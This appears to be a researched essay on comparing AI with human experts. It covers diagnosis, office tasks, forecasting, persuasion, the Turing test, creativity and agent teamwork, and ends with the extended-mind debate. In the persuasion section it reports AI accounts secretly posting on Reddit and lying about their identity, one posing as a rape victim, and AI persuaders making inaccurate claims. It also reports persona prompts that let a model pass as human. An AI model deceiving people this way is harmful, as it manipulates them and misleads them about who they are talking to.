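A program can check a proof or run a piece of code, but it can't grade a diagnosis, a business plan or an election forecast in the same way. Experts often disagree about such work, so there is no agreed answer key. Researchers instead ask other experts to grade human and AI answers without knowing which are which, or they wait for the outcome and score each answer against it.

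### Blind grading

A grader who knows that an answer came from a machine may mark it down, or be too easily impressed by it. Hiding the source helps, but graders may still recognise a model's answer by its length, layout or phrasing, so careful researchers also ask them to guess who or what wrote it. They have at least two people grade the same answers and report how often the graders agree.

The plain rate of agreement can mislead. Two graders who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

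κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these two graders agree on 87% of answers, κ is 0.05 / 0.18, or about 0.28, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. In one part of the medical study described next, two doctors graded a model's choice of tests and also agreed on 87% of answers, with a κ of 0.26. Nearly every answer got the top mark, so the grades are weak evidence that the two doctors could tell good choices from bad ones in the same way.

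### Diagnosis from written records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's late-2024 o1 models with doctors in six experiments. The most realistic one used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. For each patient, o1 and two senior doctors read the record as it stood at three moments and listed the likely diagnoses. Two other senior doctors then scored each list from 0 to 5 for how close it came to the right diagnosis. The table gives the number of patients for whom a list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

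| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived and their records held the least information. By the time they were admitted, it was only two patients ahead of the better doctor. As with the 12 accountants, a sample of two doctors can't show how the model would compare with the best diagnosticians.

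The blinding mostly worked, but less well than the paper suggests. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists, named the source correctly for 15.2% and wrongly for about 1%, so this grader evidently recognised some of them. The other grader rarely guessed, and only about half of those guesses were right. The two graders gave the same score in 54% of cases (κ = 0.51), so a single list's score is a rough measure.

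Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release saying that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to offer a second opinion on paper, whereas emergency doctors also decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and they can see and hear the patient. Brodeur and colleagues make much the same point. The 2024 version of their paper was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but they dropped the word "superhuman" in the version published in *Science*.

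The other experiments used prepared cases. On 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. On 101 of these it beat a human baseline from an earlier study. The journal had published many of the cases before the model's training data ended, so the researchers compared older and newer ones. The model found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

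Puzzles of this kind are a poor guide to ordinary practice, because editors choose them for their difficulty. Margondai and colleagues describe a Microsoft preprint in which an AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 such cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists facing rare diseases without their usual aids.

Two of the smaller experiments by Brodeur and colleagues should be read more cautiously than the paper's abstract suggests. On six unpublished cases, o1-preview's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. With so few cases, the margin of error for the estimated 20-point difference included zero. On five cases about treatment, the model's median was 89% and the doctors' was 34%. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to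 model superiority over physicians". If a marking scheme awards points for each correct item, a model that lists everything worth considering has an advantage over a doctor who writes only what she would do next.

### Omissions and harm

A list of likely diagnoses can score well and still leave out a dangerous one. Brodeur and colleagues tested for this on 18 teaching cases where doctors had agreed on the diagnoses that must not be missed. In the median case, o1-preview listed 92% of these diagnoses, but in a quarter of cases it listed 62% or fewer. It did not do significantly better than senior doctors, doctors in training or the older GPT-4. In the emergency experiment, it did not suggest a close diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients when they arrived. Nobody assessed what would have happened to those patients if a doctor had acted on its list.

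The NOHARM benchmark, released by David Wu and colleagues in 2025, measures the potential harm of AI medical advice. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated how much harm or good each possible course of action would do. The worst of 31 models gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases. About three quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. The best models still scored higher on safety than the generalist doctors who attempted the same cases. These results are based on experts' estimates of harm, since no patient received the advice.

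### Conversations with patients

Written cases also leave out the work of gathering information, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and recorded what seemed relevant. Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot that Tao Tu and colleagues described in 2024, has to ask the questions itself.

In the main experiment, actors played patients in 149 scenarios and held text conversations with AMIE and with one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. According to One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, specialist doctors who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures and equal on the other four, and the actors preferred it on 24 of their 26. The text format suited AMIE, because doctors rarely consult by typing to strangers and a model can produce a long, considerate reply in seconds. The actors also had scripts with known diagnoses, whereas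 real patients forget things, wander off the subject or have two illnesses at once.

In 2026 Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported a small study with real patients. Before an urgent-care appointment, 100 adults described their problem to AMIE in a text chat while a supervisor watched, ready to stop the conversation, but no supervisor needed to. The researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks later and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 90% of cases. Blinded graders rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as those of the patients' own doctors, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

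This is weaker evidence of superiority than the experiment with actors, but much more relevant to medical care. All 100 patients used AMIE, so the study had no comparison group to show whether it made anyone healthier. The doctors also saw the patients in person, which AMIE could not do. Current evidence supports the claim that models match or beat typical doctors at naming a disease from text, but not yet at looking after patients. Showing that would take randomised trials that measure patients' health, and Brodeur and colleagues call the need for prospective trials urgent. Whether doctors do better with a model's help is a separate question.

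### Office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied blind grading to a much wider range of jobs. The OpenAI team chose the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy and, within them, 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly computer-based work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, any files needed and a finished product made by an expert, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. The average task took an expert about seven hours.

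Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the expert's work with a model's, without being told which was which, and either picked the better one or called a tie. OpenAI's headline figure adds a model's wins and ties together, so a model can score 50% while losing more comparisons than it wins. Suppose a model wins 35 of 100 comparisons, ties 13 and loses 52. It "matches or beats" the expert 48% of the time, but by the same rule the expert matches or beats the model 65% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win would give the model 41.5% and the expert 58.5%.

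In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, so experts still won the majority. OpenAI's own models had roughly tripled their score between the 2024 and 2025 generations, and Margondai and colleagues regard that trend as the more trustworthy finding. Later models scored well above 50%. The 74% that Epoch AI gave as a top score for February 2026 came from GDPval, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 the following month.

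Disagreement among graders limits what such figures can tell us. In the original study, two experts judging the same pair agreed about 71% of the time. If they had only two options and made their mistakes independently, each would have to be wrong in about 18% of comparisons to produce that much disagreement. A model whose work was worse than the expert's on every task would then still win 18% of the time, and one whose work was always better would win only 82%. Random errors therefore pull scores towards 50% and understate the gap between model and expert, whichever is better. Systematic errors, such as a preference for neat formatting, could favour either side.

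OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% fewer tokens. OpenAI wrote and ran the test, and it sells the model. The score gain is also only between two OpenAI models, so it doesn't show how either compares with a human professional.

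A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A memo that is slightly less polished than the expert's counts the same as one that invents a court case. Some newer tests penalise serious errors more heavily. On the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, any submission with a material factual error scores zero on the main measure. Another benchmark requires finding and combining figures from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of its questions correctly in all five attempts. An employer who could not check every figure would care more about the 37.5% it failed at least once than about its win rate.

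Like contest problems, the GDPval tasks come with complete instructions, and the model delivers its work in one go. An office worker may also have to find out which files are out of date and whose approval she needs, and she may change her plan after showing a client a draft. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when the request supplied more context, which suggests that they succeed partly because the tasks are carefully written. When the assignment is clear, the best models probably now produce documents that experts like at least as much as a colleague's. Doing the colleague's job requires a wider range of abilities, and projects lasting several days require still more.

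### Scoring forecasts

Events eventually settle a forecast, so nobody has to grade it. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. If it does not happen, they score 0.81 and 0.49. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. As *ForecastBench* (2024) notes, someone who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 will score 0.25.

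Forecasters cannot expect to gain by exaggerating their confidence. If an event has a true probability q and someone forecasts p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q. The second term is the same for every forecaster. For an event with a true probability of 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, and forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 both have 0.17. Because the second term is so large and varies between questions, a fair comparison needs forecasts on the same questions or a reliable adjustment for difficulty. It also needs many questions, since skill may account for only a hundredth of a point on each.

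### How outcomes leak

Testing a model on past events is quick because the researchers already know the outcomes. But the model's training data may include those outcomes, or its search tool may find them. Even a search limited to pages first published before the forecast date can return a page that somebody updated later.

Daniel Paleka and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in December 2026 collects only settled questions, and one asks whether a minister will resign before 2030. If the minister were still in office, the question would still be open, so the answer must be yes. A model can infer this without using any knowledge of politics.

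If a model has already seen the answers to even a modest share of forecasting questions, that can erase the gap between its score and that of the best people. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people whose predictions have proved unusually accurate over many questions. If GPT-4.5 had learned the answers to a fifth of the questions and answered those perfectly, its score would have fallen to about 0.081 without any improvement in judgement.

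*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes its system as indistinguishable from superforecasters. This claim warrants caution because the comparison used questions from 2024 whose outcomes were already known, so its reliability depends on how well the researchers kept those outcomes from the system. Live tests are slower but avoid this problem because everyone answers before the event.

### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

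The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test with two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about how a published series, such as a share price, will move. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and are more often about one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

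The institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for the overall comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters. If they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with equal skill, but also with a small real difference that the test has too few questions to detect.

A more serious problem is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The AI systems have since answered new questions, so the institute has to estimate how people would have done on them, and it admits that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those who took part in 2024 worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which improves their accuracy.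 Good Judgment has an interest in defending superforecasters because it sells their predictions, but this objection is sound. The baseline represents skilled individuals working under restricted conditions, and good teams would be harder to beat.

On market questions, ForecastBench shows the systems the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared all the entrants with those prices in August. Of the 527 forecasters in the data, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their similar scores may therefore owe much to the traders' estimates, which both could see.

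### The Metaculus Cup

Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions avoid relying on an outdated baseline. On 5 September 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people third and fourth, in a field of hundreds. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any US state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing and data. It finished ahead of systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

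A high rank in a large field sounds more impressive than it is, because many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring cup, in the top 3%, but the same result put it below the middle of the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. The scoring rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer for longest, which suits a program that can check the news at any hour. Luck also affects who comes first, since a season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, compares the results to exhibition matches.

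Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison against ten professional forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals as a team finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a difference far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been about 20 points. In the individual rankings, however, four professionals placed above every bot. Together with the cup results, this suggests that the best AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as very good human forecasters, but not better than the best ones.

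AI forecasts are much faster and cheaper than human ones. A forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, Hindustan Times reports, while the startup FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Many organisations that could never justify paying for superforecasters can afford an AI forecast, even if it is no better.

The cup lasts about four months, so its results may not carry over to forecasts several years ahead. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test such long-range forecasts properly. Decision-makers also often need conditional forecasts, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.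 The institute's researchers expected newer systems to do better but still trail the best superforecasters.

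## Persuasion, conversation and cooperation

Persuasion has to be measured by the change in the person being persuaded, whereas a grader can mark a finished diagnosis or report directly. Researchers therefore ask people their opinion before and after a conversation, and randomly assign each person to talk to a human or a machine. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar in age, politics and stubbornness, so a large difference in how far their opinions move must come from the conversations. A third group chats about something unrelated. People's answers can drift when they answer the same question twice, and researchers remove this drift by subtracting the third group's change.

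### Debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, such as keeping the monarchy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation of about 14 minutes with a persuader and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. The AI persuaders were six general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

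The researchers took unusual care to find good human opponents. They held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept the best 87. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations each, and earned £140 an hour. The best performers in these three groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

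| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. Their lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with the position, perhaps because those who already agreed had less room to move.

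An average can hide a few outstanding individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each persuader. The best was a debater at 9.9 points, four below the AI systems in the same analysis. Their statistical method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, which makes outstanding people look more ordinary. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI systems, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as those systems. This is much better evidence about top performers than the study of 12 accountants provides. It is still weak evidence about a politician or priest whose audience already trusts them.

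### Quantity, speed and tailoring

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. In the second experiment, the researchers held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace. They also gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Coaching raised the debaters' effect by one point, which could be due to chance. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, while the restricted AI tied with them.

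Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of facts explains most of this. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed, and groups that made more claims generally shifted opinions further. But the coached debaters made fewer than five, since coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. The slowed AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as they did and was no more persuasive. Slowing the AI also changed the length, pace and content of its replies at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

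The experiments did not test whether tailoring arguments to the listener helps, and earlier results conflict. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had participants debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents personal details about the participant. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. The paper also reports this result as an 81.2% increase in odds, which is equivalent because odds of 1.81 to 1 are a probability of 64.4%.

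A later and much larger British study in *Science* tested 19 models. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that models were more persuasive when they packed more facts into their arguments, while personalising the arguments had little effect.

Some of those facts were false. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда* reports that when the researchers told one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Models following this instruction made about 25 claims in ten minutes, so at that accuracy nine or ten would have been wrong. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Part of the AI's advantage may be that a listener can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

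### Pennies for charity

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from these figures. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence between Claude and the canvassers is better established, with a plausible range of 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

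Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that results with fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. The canvassing team's record supports this objection. The team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 people, or about £36 each, while the experiment asked people to donate small change they had just been given. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their faces or voices.

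The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five after the others. Much of the change in opinion had disappeared, whether a person or an AI had produced it, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. In earlier trials, about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

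Linch judges that AI is between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and reaching a mass audience. This is consistent with the experiments, because researchers paid the participants for their continued attention. Simon thinks getting attention is the harder part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful, but much smaller than one would expect from the price of running a model.

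In one test outside the laboratory, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users. The AI also lied about who it was, in one case posing as a rape victim, so the result reflects deception as well as skill in argument.

### Passing as human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a version played by students and online volunteers. Each judge talked to a person and a model at the same time for five minutes. Some models received a persona prompt, with instructions to behave like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

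| System | Persona prompt | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

The instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model. By default, chatbots are polite, thorough and well informed, and judges recognise that manner.

A perfect imitation of a person would win 50% of the time, since the judge could only guess. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, which means that judges were looking for the wrong signs and found them more often in the machine than in the real person. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, did about as well as GPT-4o, though it is far less capable. Some judges apparently took its unhelpfulness as a sign that it was human.

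The result depends on the judges' expectations as well as on the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed the test in Finnish, and attributes this partly to judges underestimating how much a model could know about Finland. Judges who know current models better might be harder to fool.

The format also matters. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted with one partner for two minutes. Players facing a bot identified it correctly 60% of the time, which is better than guessing. They weren't talking to a real person at the same time, so their results aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

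Passing the test shows that a model can pass for a human stranger in a short written chat. This ability matters in itself, especially because it is useful for fraud. The test does not measure intelligence, and five minutes of small talk would not reveal whether the model could remember a friend's troubles from one month to the next.

### Emotional intelligence

Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025). A typical question describes a situation, such as a colleague losing a promotion to somebody less experienced, and asks what the person probably feels or which response would help most. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

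Those people took the tests years earlier and under different conditions, so the size of the gap is approximate. Some of the questions might also have been in the models' training data. However, the researchers had ChatGPT write new questions for each test, and people found them about as hard as the originals, so it had done more than memorise an answer key.

Such a test measures knowledge about emotions. It gives all the relevant information in words and offers a short list of answers, whereas a friend has to notice that someone has gone quiet, work out why, and decide whether to say anything. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) include emotional intelligence and social reasoning among the abilities that developers' published benchmarks largely leave out. They argue that training data record what people wrote and did, but seldom the thoughts and feelings behind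 it. If so, models may be better at describing emotions in general than at reading a particular person.

People often feel that models understand them. One Useful Thing mentions a study in which GPT-4 was better than 85% of human advisers at helping people see an upsetting situation differently, and the donors in the charity experiment rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers. Neither result shows whether a model feels anything, and a higher test score wouldn't either, because a psychologist can answer a question about grief correctly without grieving.

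### Creativity

Divergent thinking is the ability to come up with many varied ideas. A quick test of it asks people for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the contexts in which it usually appears, and calculates

score = 100 × average of (1 − similarity)

over all pairs among the first seven valid words. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts and add little, while "cat" and "parliament" add more.

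Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several models with about 100,000 people on this test in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, published in January 2026. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person. But the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth averaged even higher. The models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may score higher.

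A higher score would show little, because a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would also do well. The test also measures variety only within each list, so it does not detect repetition between lists. GPT-4 used the word "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, while people's most common word appeared in fewer than 2% of theirs. A company that asked one model for ideas a hundred times would get many of the same ideas, whereas a hundred people would give it a hundred different lists.

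Measuring usefulness requires human judges. One Useful Thing cites an early comparison in which outside judges preferred GPT-4's ideas for new businesses to those of trained business students. As with the word test, the model did better than a respectable average, but the comparison did not include the best people in the field.

### Teams of agents

Cooperation requires agents to divide up work, keep each other informed and do what they said they would. To measure it separately from ability at the task, researchers need to know how well one agent does alone. *CooperBench* (2026), by Arpandeep Khatua, Hao Zhu and colleagues, compares pairs of agents with single agents on programming tasks. Each task involves writing two additions to an existing program, and the additions can conflict with each other. Either two agents write one addition each and exchange messages, or one agent writes both.

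Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent doing all the work. Their messages were often vague, late or wrong. Agents also broke commitments and made false assumptions about what their partners were doing. Two copies of a model have the same knowledge, but a decision made by one isn't automatically available to the other. The study had no human pairs, so it doesn't show how far behind people these agents were.

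Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends largely on how easily the work divides. Yubin Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), found that a coordinated team did about 81% better on financial analysis, where members can look into separate questions at once. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The thousands of agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem also succeeded together, although OpenAI's staff passed findings between groups.

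The only direct comparison with people here comes from a company press release. Skillprint (2026), which sells a service for testing how people and AI work together, had teams play a video game whose characters are tied together by a rope. Human teams won 84% of their games and AI teams won 14%. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and were much newer than those in the academic studies.

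Skillprint ran 800 games with AI teams but only 25 with human teams. The human teams won 21 of their 25 games, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 65% to 94%, so luck cannot explain the gap between human and AI teams. Poor coordination could explain it, but so could poor jumping, because the game demands well-timed jumps and a model that misjudges a ledge will fail however well it cooperates. The press release gives no results for models playing alone.

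Skillprint reports that AI teams won less often as they grew from two members to three and four, and attributes this to coordination problems. But mistakes by individual players would produce the same pattern even with perfect teamwork. If each player had a 50% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, and any one mistake lost the game, a team of two would win 25% of the time and a team of four about 6%.

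## Tools as part of human intelligence

Many of the human baselines described so far come from people who had fewer aids than usual. The accountants could not ask a colleague, the canvassers had to type, and the physicians in one diagnosis study had no search engine. Researchers set such limits to isolate what a person can do without help, but almost nobody works that way. An AI system has a much harder standard to beat when people can use a notebook, a library, a computer and their colleagues. If they can also use AI, it is no longer clear what the comparison measures.

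### Amplifying intelligence

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of the hours he regarded as technical thinking. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85% of this time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, he often saw the answer within seconds. He proposed that computers do this preparation while people set goals, form hypotheses and judge the results. He expected the partnership to think better than any brain had before. He also wrote that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, and that the partnership might be productive for 10 years or 500 before then.

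Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, developed the idea in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He borrowed the notion of intelligence amplification, which means making people better at solving problems without changing their brains. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with language, tools and methods. To show how much depends on the tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slow and clumsy. He argued that people who had only such pencils would write and revise less, and would therefore think differently.

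### Inga and Otto

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that some tools are part of a person's mind. Licklider and Engelbart's case did not depend on this thesis, which has become known as the extended mind.

In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape rotated by 90 degrees takes about a second, while pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, so the button helps them think as well as move the shape.

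Suppose a player has a brain implant that rotates the image equally fast. Clark and Chalmers expect us to accept the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work outside the head, and excluding it for being outside would be circular, since the dispute is about whether thinking can happen there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that when something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

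A longer example extends the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed this even before she thought of it, just as people believe many things they are not thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so according to Clark and Chalmers, he also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

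One could object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does, just as it would be pointless to explain Inga's trip by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but has written "51st Street" in his notebook, and so walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs, although nothing inside their heads differs.

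Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them. Being unable to read the notebook briefly, as when Otto is in the shower, does not disqualify it, because Inga cannot consult her memory when she is asleep either. For most people, the internet would fail several of these conditions, but another person might meet them, such as a spouse who always remembers the names.

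### Connected to a mind, or part of one

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have argued since 2001 that this reasoning confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. Warm air makes the metal strip in a thermostat bend, but the bending takes place in the strip, not in the air. In the same way, a notebook could affect Otto's thinking without being part of it. They add that ink marks mean something only because people agree on how to read them, whereas thoughts have meaning without such agreement.

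Clark replies that the notebook does not have to think by itself, just as a single neuron does not think but can belong to a system that does. This answers the objection that his view treats mere connection to a mind as enough to make something part of it, but it leaves open which roles in a system make something part of a mind. Critics can also reverse the parity principle. If looking something up on paper is only an aid to thought, then perhaps a device that did the same in the head would be only an aid too. Someone undecided has little reason to prefer one version of the principle to the other.

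In 2004, Robert Rupert proposed a more modest account, known as embedded cognition, in which thinking happens inside the body but depends heavily on tools and surroundings. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, the disagreement is over whether any part of what we normally call the environment is literally part of the mind. Rupert argues that his account explains the same behaviour with less change to our ideas. He also points out that human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack: people remember words better when they came up with them themselves, for instance, and old associations interfere with learning new ones. Defenders of the extended mind answer that such details are not essential to remembering, because we would still say that a creature from another planet remembered things even if it had none of these peculiarities.

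Both accounts predict that Otto will reach the museum with his notebook and get lost without it, so watching him cannot settle which is right. The shared prediction is enough to show that a human baseline depends on the tools people have.

### Whether a chatbot qualifies

A chatbot fits the four conditions less well than a notebook does. Margondai and colleagues observe that Otto trusts his notebook automatically, which would be unwise with a system that makes confident mistakes. They prefer the term "AI extender", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 for AI that extends a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust.

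When someone asks a chatbot a new question, the answer could not already have been her belief under the fourth condition, because she has never accepted it before. A chatbot that searches her own saved notes is closer to Otto's notebook. A conversation with a chatbot could still be part of her thinking in the way the Tetris button is, because the Tetris argument requires only that the tool actively help solve the problem.

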